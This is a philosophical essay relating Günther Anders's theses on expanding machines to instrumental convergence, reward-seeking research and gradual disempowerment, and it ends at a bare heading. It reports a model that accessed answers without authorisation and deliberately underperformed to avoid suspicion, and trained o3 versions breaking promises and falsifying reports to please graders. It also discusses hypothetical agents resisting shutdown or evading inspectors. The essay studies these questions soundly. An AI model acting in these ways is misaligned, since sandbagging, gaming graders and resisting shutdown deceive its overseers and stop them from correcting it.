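Anders called his method exaggeration "in the direction of truth" and defended it partly by comparing it to a microscope. The comparison is a fair account of how to notice something. However, someone using a microscope knows the magnification and can work out the object's real size, while Anders doesn't say how much he exaggerates.

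The other part follows from the Promethean gap. A measured description would leave feeling and imagination lagging, so Anders wanted to stretch both beyond what they usually do, as a kind of exercise. That justifies the books as training, which can work well even if it isn't an accurate forecast.

A claim answers the objection only if it could have proved false and people at the time did not already expect it to come true. Anders's remark in volume 2 that devices would become smaller, quieter, more networked and almost invisible could have proved false, but it described something people already expected. Microprocessors were on sale by then, and Butler had noticed in 1863 that machines often shrink as they develop, as clocks had shrunk into watches.

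His 1958 essay on privacy makes better predictions. Most people who worried about surveillance then were thinking of hidden microphones. Anders wrote that the perfect subjects of such a system would "happily" take part in their own exposure, and that privacy would come to look like an excuse for hiding something illicit. Both predictions were specific, and neither was obvious in 1958. But they concern surveillance, and would hold even if no machine ever became intelligent.

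Anders's claim about responsibility also still holds, in a narrow form. He said that machines would make decisions, and that people would feel relieved to hand those decisions over and would use the result as an excuse. Researchers can test this by watching what officials do when a computer offers them an answer. Anders meant the claim more as a description of 1956 than as a forecast.

Anders's claim that the "workers quotient" falls is specific enough to be proved wrong. Decades later, most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs, but the quotient measures how many workers a society needs, not how many it employs. His claim that technology has become the subject of history is much harder to test, because he does not say what would count against it. Wiener, by contrast, repeated his friends' estimate that a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. The program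 Belle reached that level in 1983, two years before the 25 years were up.

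## How did Anders explain machines that expand without wanting anything?

Anders argued that machines expand because they depend on things outside themselves. A machine runs well only if its fuel, spare parts, operators and buyers are available when it needs them, so there is always a reason to make them as regular as the machine itself. Once that happens, they and the machine work as one larger machine, which has its own outside dependencies, and the process repeats. None of this requires a machine to want anything. This argument is the closest Anders comes to giving a mechanism for his claim that technology has become the subject of history. It also resembles instrumental convergence, a later argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources.

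### From one machine to one apparatus

Anders makes the argument in two chapters of volume 2, from 1960 and 1969, both titled "The Obsolescence of Machines". In the first, he starts with a firm, which has to coordinate its teams of workers using telephones and punch-card machines. He calls this organisation an apparatus as literally as a machine is one, and a more advanced one because it combines more energy and effort. A single machine needs this organisation because it would otherwise have no raw materials and nothing to do. The firm needs other firms for the same reason, and eventually all of them.

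Anders ends this chain with a single apparatus that has nothing outside it and in which every thing and every person has a function. He says this equation, "apparatus = world", is not yet true, but he thinks present-day machines can be understood only as "candidates" for a place in the universal machine. He had already written in volume 1, in Fuchs's translation, that "the machine system is our 'world'". The 1960 chapter adds that machines are moving toward this single apparatus and explains why.

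In the 1969 chapter, Anders sets out ten theses. The first five describe the expansion:

1. Machines expand. Each one tends towards a state in which the outside processes it needs run as reliably as it does. Anders lists maintenance, materials, energy, removal of the product, the creation of demand and the pace of consumption.
2. The expansion is insatiable. A machine, M1, forms a larger machine, M2, with the processes it has absorbed. M2 has needs of its own, and by absorbing whatever meets them it becomes M3, and so on without limit.
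3. The number of machines is falling. Households keep buying washing machines and motorcycles, but these work only as parts of something larger, and nobody can say where one machine ends and the next begins.
4. Machines lose rank. A machine that turns into a component becomes something inferior, much as a person does who turns into a cog.
5. All machines are becoming one. If the process finishes, the word "machine" will no longer have a plural. Anders thinks only a nuclear war could end the repetition first.

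In his first thesis, Anders attributes a "will to power" to every machine and immediately adds that he means Nietzsche's expression as a metaphor. The word *Zuverlässigkeit* (reliability) matters more in that thesis. Lukoschik (2003) quotes it from the German in *Maschinerie und die abgetötete menschliche Tätigkeit*, whereas the free English text has the outside processes running with "mechanical precision". Anders's argument is about being able to count on things. A hospital's emergency generator, for example, has to start, but it doesn't have to be especially precise.

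The first thesis leaves a gap, because a machine may work better with more reliable supplies without anything making them more reliable. A lathe locked in a shed would benefit from a steady supply of steel, but it absorbs nothing. Somebody or something has to act on the advantage, and Anders doesn't identify who or what in any of the ten theses.

The second thesis has a different problem, which is that a factory can make its coal supply reliable without buying the mine, by signing a contract or keeping a large heap of coal in the yard. Anders can reply that a dependable supplier already belongs to the same "functional whole", whoever owns it. That reply makes his claim much easier to defend, but also makes it nearly true by definition. If dependence alone turns two machines into one, then a medieval mill and the farms around it were already a single machine, and it is hard to see what has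 been growing since.

### The power failure of 1965

Anders's one detailed case is the failure of the electricity grid on 9 November 1965, which blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada for several hours. A minor fault in one corner of the grid brought down the whole. Anders describes people stuck in the New York subway and in lifts, milk going off in refrigerators, and operating theatres in the dark. He also describes a condemned man left sitting for hours in the electric chair, which is almost certainly invented, as New York had executed nobody since 1963. (Anders half admits it by saying that the scene is not hard to imagine.)

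What struck him was that the refrigerators and trains were in perfect order and useless. They had turned out to be parts of a machine, as his third thesis held. But the failure also showed him something that the first five theses had left out, namely that merging makes machines more vulnerable. The remaining theses follow from this:

6. The bigger the machine, the greater the danger to parts that used to work separately.
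7. Each part therefore needs protection from a breakdown of the whole, and the whole needs protection from a breakdown of any part.
8. The larger machine must allow each part an emergency reserve, so that the centre is temporarily dispensable.
9. Planners will have to work out the best size for a complex of machines. The best may be neither the smallest nor the largest.
10. People in rich and poor countries have to take different attitudes to technology. Anders thinks it would be crazy to preach suspicion of machines to a starving person whom mass-produced tractors could save.

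A short calculation shows why the sixth thesis is plausible. Suppose each machine in a network has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year, independently of the others, and any breakdown stops the whole network. The chance that a network of *n* machines stops that year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one machine, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred.

The assumption that any breakdown stops everything does not normally hold for a power grid. Utilities connect their grids largely so that one can help another when a generator fails, which makes small failures less disruptive. But the connections also occasionally let a fault spread much further than it could have before. Anders grants that interconnection has brought "enormous benefits", and his ninth thesis makes sense only if he means it, since otherwise the best machine would always be the smallest.

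Anders gets the idea of reserves from the cars, which kept running through the blackout while the electric trains stood still. In his account, cars still depend on petrol, and so on refineries and imports, which depend on international politics. But because a car has a tank, it can keep running for a while after the supply stops, and could outlast a short strike at the refineries.

This observation also repairs the problem with the second thesis, though Anders doesn't use it that way. How far a machine has merged into a larger one can be measured by how long it keeps working when cut off. An electric train lasts a few seconds, a car may last several days, and the medieval mill perhaps lasts until its millstone wears out. This measure makes the claim that machines are becoming one testable, because the claim predicts that these times get shorter. The blackout is weaker evidence for the claim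 than Anders suggests. It showed that a great many devices depended on one grid in 1965, but a single failure can't show that they were becoming more dependent, or that everything else would follow.

The later theses are hard to reconcile with the tone of the earlier chapter, which ends by saying that the struggle for a single machine "can no longer fail". In the later theses, Anders gives planners the task of finding an optimal size and stopping there, which would require some control over the process. But about a page later, he questions whether people have any such free control over technology.

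Anders had already seen part of the difficulty in 1960, when he wrote that a total machine would risk total paralysis and so had an interest in leaving its parts some independence. Maschewski and Nosthoff quote the German version of the maxim he imagines it addressing to each part, roughly "I need the whole of you, but in an emergency I don't need you". Independence that the machine grants for its own sake would not give people much freedom. But in the ninth thesis he goes further, allowing that a complex of machines may be too big to be worth having.

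### Who does the absorbing?

Machines that don't want to expand may still expand because someone else wants them to. Lukoschik points out that Anders uses odd verbs for machines, saying that they strive, press forward and succeed, as living things do. Lukoschik thinks these verbs are more than decoration, and that Anders wants to attack the belief that people are always the ones who ultimately act. On this reading, the initiative would pass to the system of machines past some threshold, and people would only join in.

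Lukoschik compares this with Marx, who wrote of money that "seeks" to multiply itself. Marx saw capital as a relation between people that looks like a thing, so he could restate the metaphor as a description of what owners, workers and buyers do to each other. Anders rarely explains his metaphor in literal terms.

Anders's remarks elsewhere suggest an explanation. In *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, Schraube (2005) discusses his account of how products need other products. A car needs petrol, oil, spare parts, roads and refineries, and its owner has to adopt this "thirst" as his own. People don't buy cars in order to get more refineries built, but every purchase helps to pay for one. Schraube also quotes Anders's description of the most important modern objects as "reified maxims and ossified modes of action". On this view, machines can tend to expand without wanting anything because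 they embody decisions that people made earlier, and using them commits other people to carrying those decisions on.

Managers have a more direct motive, since securing supplies obviously helps keep their plants running. Lukoschik cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that as industrial production became more complicated, it needed a secure supply of more things, and that labour, land and money therefore had to be for sale. This argument supports Anders on the need for reliability but suggests a different result, because a firm that can buy what it needs at any time has less reason to absorb the seller.

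Some of the people involved want expansion for its own sake, or at least for the profits. In a note to his introduction, Anders accuses the American arms lobby of producing false statistics about Soviet weapons to create demand for its own weapons. He also says that in the third industrial revolution, whatever can be made must be made and then used. This is a norm, so it works only as long as people accept it.

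Competition could explain much of the remaining expansion. If two firms make the same product and one keeps running out of parts, the other will tend to win its customers, so reliable supply chains spread even if no manager has a plan for them. Anders gives this little weight because he wants a tendency that holds under both capitalism and communism. He says his theses are valid for both systems or for neither. But in an earlier chapter he asks whether a less centralised economy might leave more loopholes for freedom than a planned one. He finds the question "ultra-reactionary" but says it would be cowardly to ignore it. If the answer is yes, how far the apparatus closes depends on economic institutions as well as on the nature of machines.

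On the best reading of this tendency, people extend the apparatus because technical dependence gives them reasons to, and competition between firms or states makes it hard to refuse. Schraube denies that Anders is a technological determinist, since so much of his work is about the danger to people's freedom to act. But Schraube also complains that Anders rarely finds out what those people think. In an essay on Japanese pachinko players, for example, Anders proposes to ask the player what draws him to the machine, then supplies the explanation himself. He treats engineers and managers much the same way in the ten theses.

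### The same conclusion from an agent's reasoning

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached a similar conclusion from a very different starting point, arguing that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes, he took his approach from microeconomics rather than from speculation about machine psychology. He held that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration and themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

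Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, put the point more generally. His instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, will pursue similar intermediate goals because these help them achieve their final ones. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system would automatically want something sensible.

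The argument needs four premises. The system must have a goal and choose its actions by how much they further that goal. Some means, such as staying in operation, must help with nearly every goal. The system must be able to recognise these means and have some way of getting them. And nothing else, such as the effort required or a competing goal, can outweigh the benefit. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of π. Its goal has nothing to do with people or power, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, and there is always another digit to calculate.

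Two of these premises have close counterparts in Anders. Omohundro starts with a goal and Anders with a function, and both then ask what it depends on. The fourth premise has a rough counterpart in the ninth thesis, which concerns the size at which the drawbacks of expansion outweigh the benefits. The third has no counterpart, because a washing machine cannot recognise that it needs electricity. In Anders's account, the people around it have to recognise this. The main difference between the arguments is therefore that Omohundro and Bostrom attribute expansion to an agent's reasoning, whereas Anders attributes it to a system of things and people, none of whom need to intend the result.

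Both arguments also face the objection that something can be useful without being likely to happen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises this objection to the AI argument. Power may be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and those that do may not go to catastrophic lengths. Most people want money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Anders's first thesis has the same gap between usefulness and likelihood. The gap is narrower for an AI agent that chooses actions by their usefulness, because the usefulness of power can lead it to seek power, but how far it would go is an open question.

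In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts how much it predicts. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which of its options would give it more power. For instance, whether control of a bank gives an agent more power than control of a water company depends on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power would control both the bank and the water company, so it wouldn't have to choose between them.

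*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, while people and other evolved agents pursue several goals that often conflict. On this view, truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible. The objection is strongest against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. An agent with several goals would still need electricity to pursue them, although it would have more reasons to stop before taking everyone else's. The objection does not apply to Anders's argument, which has no central optimiser. But without one, he has less reason to expect a single apparatus to emerge, because nobody in his account is aiming for it and the many people who extend it may get in each other's way.

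### One data centre, two arguments

For example, a data centre needs electricity, chips, maintenance and customers. If a company runs it with ordinary software, it expands in the way Anders describes. An AI agent could instead run it with the goal of completing as many computing jobs as possible, and be capable enough to plan for that.

| What it needs | Anders's version | Instrumental convergence |
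|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The company signs long contracts and then pays for a power station | An outage means fewer completed jobs, so the agent secures its own supply |
| Chips | The company orders years ahead, and a manufacturer builds a factory to fill the orders | More chips mean more jobs, so the agent keeps buying them |
| Maintenance | The company standardises parts and trains technicians to replace them quickly | The agent arranges repairs, and has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off |
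| Customers | The company sells services that customers build their own businesses on | The agent needs customers only as a source of jobs or money |

In Anders's version, the building is M1. Together with the power station, the chip factory, the technicians and the customers who depend on it, it forms M2. The power station needs gas and the chip factory needs very pure water, so M2 has to expand to include those supplies, and M3 begins to form. Everyone involved may have an ordinary aim, such as keeping a job or filling an order.

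Much of the arithmetic is the same in both versions. Suppose power cuts reduce a data centre's output by 5% each year, and a backup generator would cut that loss to 1% but cost the equivalent of 2% of output, for a net gain of 2%. A manager who wants revenue and an agent that wants completed jobs will both buy the generator, so an observer who sees only the purchase can't tell which of them made it.

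Anders's and Omohundro's accounts differ on what happens when someone tries to change the data centre's purpose. Suppose the owners want it to use as little energy as possible. The agent has a reason to resist, because it judges the change by its current goal, and accepting the new one would mean fewer jobs get done. This is Omohundro's point about protecting goals, which has no counterpart in Anders's account. Anders's data centre can switch from weather forecasts to advertising without any resistance from the machinery, and it will need just as much electricity afterwards.

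The two cases also differ in who would resist switching the data centre off. The agent might try to prevent it by copying itself elsewhere or misleading its operators. In Anders's version, the resistance comes from people: the hospital that keeps its records there, the town that lives off the power station, and the bank that financed both. They would have good reasons and may well succeed. Such a system can therefore be as hard to turn off as an agent with its own goals, though whether it can be as dangerous is a separate question.

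Anders's argument and the argument about AI agents with goals call for different precautions, and one of Anders's could backfire. His eighth thesis recommends an emergency reserve for every part of a large machine. This is good engineering for a data centre without goals. But an AI agent running the data centre would want its own reserve of electricity, because its operators could then no longer stop it by cutting the supply. It would be safer to give the reserve to a hospital that relies on the data centre, so that the hospital could manage alone for as long as it took to shut the agent down.

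## Does the absence of machine goals make the parallel with alignment superficial?

The parallel is mostly superficial as far as the technical problem goes. The alignment argument concerns a capable system that pursues something its developers did not intend, and Anders never describes one. His machines do what people built them to do, and his complaint is about the people. But people can also lose control to a process in which no machine has a goal of its own, and Anders did describe that.

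### The alignment argument in five premises

Writers on alignment put the argument in different ways, but most versions need these five premises:

1. AI becomes more capable than people at most or all intellectual tasks. *Anders holds this for calculation only.*
2. Such AI pursues goals, choosing its actions for the results it expects from them. *Anders lacks this premise and would probably reject it.*
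3. High capability is compatible with almost any goal. *Anders holds half of this.*
4. Training does not reliably produce the goal that the developers intended. *Anders lacks this.*
5. A system with the wrong goal resists correction. *Anders agrees that machines become hard to stop, but for a different reason.*

If all five are true, people may build a system that works against them and then be unable to outwit it or switch it off. If any one is false, the argument is much weaker. For example, if the system accepted correction, its developers could notice the wrong goal and retrain the system.

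Anders would probably reject the premise about goals because he thinks of a device as something with a task that its makers chose. The "will to power" he attributes to machines is only a metaphor.

Anders accepts half of the third premise, because he never expects a powerful machine to have good judgement. The "Electric Brain" in his MacArthur story calculates superbly but cannot weigh whether a war is just. The other half, that a very capable machine could have a good goal, would not have reassured him. In volume 2, he calls it short-sighted to ask only that people use technology for good ends, because that assumes they are free to decide what to do with it. He suspects that the danger lies in the nature of technology rather than in its misuse.

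### The case for calling the parallel superficial

Alignment researchers share Wiener's worry about misspecified objectives, where a machine pursues the purpose people gave it instead of the one they wanted. This problem hardly arises for the machines that concern Anders most, because they have no objective to pursue. A hydrogen bomb, for example, does what its designers intended when it destroys a city.

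The parallel also leaves out deception. An engineer inspecting an electrical transformer can assume that it does not run better during inspections, but nobody can safely assume this about a capable AI agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported about its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

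An adversary that plans also defeats some ordinary safety engineering. Suppose two inspectors each miss 10% of the faults in a machine, independently and at random. Then 1% of faults get past both, and a third such inspector would cut that to 0.1%. This works because nothing places the faults where inspectors tend to miss them. An agent that knows what the inspectors check can hide things where none of them looks, and adding a third inspector who checks the same places would not help.

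The remedies therefore have little in common. Alignment researchers try to specify objectives better, build tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, and make systems that do not resist being switched off. Anders wants people to train their moral imagination, which would not help an engineer find out which of two models is deceptive. A perfect solution to alignment would not reduce the danger of the atomic bomb either. On this view, Anders and the alignment researchers agree that people may lose control of what they make but disagree almost entirely about how that would happen.

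I think most of this is right, but it takes for granted that everyone can tell which things have goals.

### What it means for a machine to have a goal

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether a machine has goals without searching for them inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One is to use physics, and another is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

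For Dennett, something has goals to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and adds something to other methods of prediction. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, to use his example, predicts nothing we couldn't predict from its weight. A practical test in the same spirit is to block the usual route to the supposed goal and see whether the thing finds another.

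The power grid of 1965 fails this test. A relay in Ontario cut off a line that was carrying more current than the relay's setting allowed. The current moved to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, so their relays cut them off too. Each relay did what its setting required, and the combined result was a blackout that the design fully explains. Anyone who thought that the grid wanted to keep the lights on would have wrongly expected it to sacrifice a few suburbs to save New York.

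A chess program counts as goal-directed, since someone who cannot read its code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen and that, if the opponent guards one square, it will attack through another. But it is not dangerous, because it models only the board. It will not stop anyone from unplugging it, since no chess move could prevent that. A dangerous goal-directed machine would need a model of the world that includes the people who could interfere with it.

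Firms are a harder case for the objection, because Anders counts a firm as an apparatus in the literal sense. When regulators ban one profitable practice, they expect firms to look for another. A firm can mislead an inspector and plan years ahead. It can even have a misspecified objective. Owners who tie a chief executive's pay to the share price may get a higher share price and a worse company. So at least some parts of Anders's apparatus have goals.

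However, a firm gets its foresight from its staff, who understand at least part of the plan and may tell a journalist about it or refuse to carry it out. Anders also shows little interest in what firms are trying to achieve. He instead describes how they secure their supplies and fit together, which is much the same whether they make tractors or bombs.

The last case is a language-model agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. If one command fails, it tries another. It also has information about far more of the world than the chess program does, since its training data includes discussions of developers, tests and off switches. But it can be hard to tell which goal it has. An agent that aims to help the user and one that aims for a high score will behave identically whenever helping the user earns the high score. To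 tell them apart, someone has to test the agent in a situation where the two aims conflict.

Anders often writes as if machines had desires. In 1960 he wrote that things exist for a machine only as something to seize, whether as raw material, components or customers, and that any part of the universe still outside the machine is a task left undone. A machine like this resembles Yudkowsky's AI, which has a use for everybody's atoms, more than Anders's indifferent atom bomb does. But by Dennett's standard, such language is justified only if it improves predictions, and most of what Anders predicts with it follows from firms' need for reliable supplies.

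### Do trained models acquire aims of their own?

Language models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, a user asks for an odd number, but the model finds information suggesting that a grader rewards even numbers and disregards the user's request.

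To measure this tendency, the researchers set up conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of other authorities, such as users. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. No document shows a model acting on the preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. A model that aims to serve users should lean towards the users' style in both cases, while a reward-seeker should lean towards the grader's. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

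They first tried the method on models they had each trained to please one authority. It identified the right authority in most cases and did worst on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the rise was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. The average rose whether the grader's rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the results changed much less over the run, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

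Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty with a task in which the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

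| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep a promise, and usually did when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model showed a similar pattern in a second task, where it had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports.

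This is close to a direct use of Dennett's test. The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader, and its behaviour changed as we would expect if it wanted reward. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat. On one measure, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

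The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it does not cover the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not on another, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a single goal drives everything the model does.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the result. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method needs more tuning. Still, the failed replication counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

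Why would training produce an aim that nobody chose? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and *w* is how strongly training reinforces the attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts show the trait, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40%. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the covariance is 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so the trait's share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. A second round raises it to about 69%.

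The paper's toy experiment rewards actions only for their quality, but the trait still spreads if it tends to accompany good actions and declines if it tends to accompany poor ones. If no action shows the trait at the start, it doesn't spread. Butler had the general idea in 1863, when he compared people's use of machines to natural selection.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

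Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts during training. If they all involve the same kind of task, the model can practise a trick that works only on that task as often as it practises working out what the grader rewards. If the attempts are split equally among 100 kinds of task, it can practise each specialised trick only 10 times, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards on all 1,000 attempts. This is awkward for developers, because adding more varied tasks is also the standard remedy when a model has learned the wrong thing.

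It is much less clear whether reward-seeking models resist correction. Højmark and colleagues argue that reward seeking may be hard to train away, since a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly can score as well as a model with the intended goal, but they did not test this. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists the matter as unresolved. The worry is greatest for a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later, but current models are more likely to seek reward for its own sake.

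Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why training might favor models that simply seek reward over models that scheme. A scheming model needs an extra step of reasoning, that it should please its overseers only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses that step in training, it may lose it. A model that simply sought reward might even let people switch it off if it expected a reward for doing so. It would still be a poor choice for work that nobody can grade.

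### Danger without a goal-directed machine

Anders's defenders can reply that people may lose control even if no single machine is trying to take it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gives them some support in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

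Critch's main story is about companies that adopt software to automate their management. Companies that refuse fall behind. The automated ones trade more and more with each other, faster than regulators can follow, and they sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the business. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding faster production.

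Anders gave competition little weight in his account of expanding machines. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the "agent-agnostic" concept, explains in a comment as tkgilbert that the term applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular agents do. Anders similarly expected workers to remain unfree after capitalism, because he blamed technology more than property ownership for their condition.

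Another of Critch's stories is even closer to Anders. Two countries build systems to detect an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people make the final move, but they have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. Keeping people involved makes no difference because they have committed in advance to acting on the machine's output, as the officials did in Anders's story about MacArthur.

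Such a process can look much like an agent with a goal. If a regulator closes one company, another takes over its customers, so the process passes the test of finding another route. Critch mentions that one could define agents to include these processes, but he advises against it because it would cause confusion. The process also differs from a planner in substance, because competition replaces a company after something has gone wrong, whereas a planner can see the obstacle coming. A market cannot behave well this year to escape regulation next year, although a company in it can.

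It is unclear how much of the parallel this saves, because Critch's companies do have goals. He loosely describes these goals as maximising production, and adds that the companies' true objectives lie in large, opaque networks that their developers tuned for good business results. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it is hard to see why it would let the oxygen they need run out. One explanation is that the AI systems are misaligned, in which case the story is partly an ordinary alignment failure.

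The other explanation is that the systems mostly follow their owners' instructions, but the owners fail to agree with each other. For example, a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking decisions with it because rival boards have already done the same, even though all the boards would prefer to slow down together. This is a real possibility, and better alignment alone might not prevent it. But it is a failure of bargaining among people, and well-aligned AI might even help them negotiate.

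Critch thinks safety probably requires both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, which is work for developers, and getting governments and companies to reduce competitive pressure and cooperate more. Anders's work is relevant only to the competitive pressure. Critch's reply therefore preserves the claim that Anders saw one way of losing control to machines, but that way is closer to gradual disempowerment than to alignment.

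### A verdict on each premise

On superior capability, the absence of goals makes no difference. Anders shares this premise for calculation but not for judgement in general.

The parallel with alignment is superficial with respect to the pursuit of goals. Firms are a partial exception, but Anders does not use this exception. The o3 results make his omission more serious, because they suggest that at least some trained models have aims in the sense that matters for prediction.

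Anders's work has a real but modest parallel to the premise that capability is compatible with almost any goal. Writing about a calculator, he saw that a machine can excel at its task while taking nothing else into account. He did not consider what would happen if such a machine could choose its own means.

Anders has no counterpart to the premise that training can miss the intended goal. In his books, designers decide what a machine is for, and it then does that. He could hardly have anticipated reinforcement learning, but the idea of a learning machine with the wrong objective was available, since Wiener was writing about it between Anders's two volumes.

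The charge that the parallel is superficial is weakest when applied to resistance to correction. Anders explained how people come to depend on a machine until turning it off would do them too much harm, and that dependence would be an obstacle to correction even if the machine never resisted. He doesn't describe a machine that plans to prevent its own shutdown, but the evidence that reward-seeking leads to one is still thin.

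## How close did Anders come to the argument for gradual disempowerment?

Anders came much closer to the argument for gradual disempowerment than to the one about alignment. In 1979 he described an economy that needs fewer and fewer workers even though no manager wants unemployment, and he thought people had already lost control of where history was going. But the economy he described still needs people as consumers, whereas the later argument allows for one that doesn't need them at all. The later argument also starts from the assumption that society serves people's interests, which Anders never believed.

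### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the economy, culture and the state provide roughly what people want. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. The paper suggests that this dependence probably matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

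"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas provide it, mostly for their own benefit. Customers can pay because they do useful work too, so nobody in the chain has to care about them.

AI could break this chain by doing the work instead. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to whatever the machines couldn't do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum was worth doing. If AI can do that as well, workers may have no other work to move to and may lose the wages that pay for most of what they buy. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. As with Critch's "agent-agnostic" processes, no AI system has to seek power for any of this to happen.

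Culture depends on human minds. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed it would tend to die out with its believers, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. That limit disappears if AI systems can pass ideas to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

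The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force might never refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or other resources and can ignore their citizens.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, takes up the comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose any incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments spend a lot of oil money on their citizens but give them little say in politics, so they are better examples of citizens losing influence than of governments neglecting them.

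The tax also shows why losses in one domain speed up losses in the others. If a government taxes AI and shares out the money, citizens come to depend on the state as the state stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the fix for the economy leaves everything depending on the state. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to want a different policy or to get one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including AI delegates that represent people's interests and limits on what AI systems may own, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

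### An earlier version and the main criticisms

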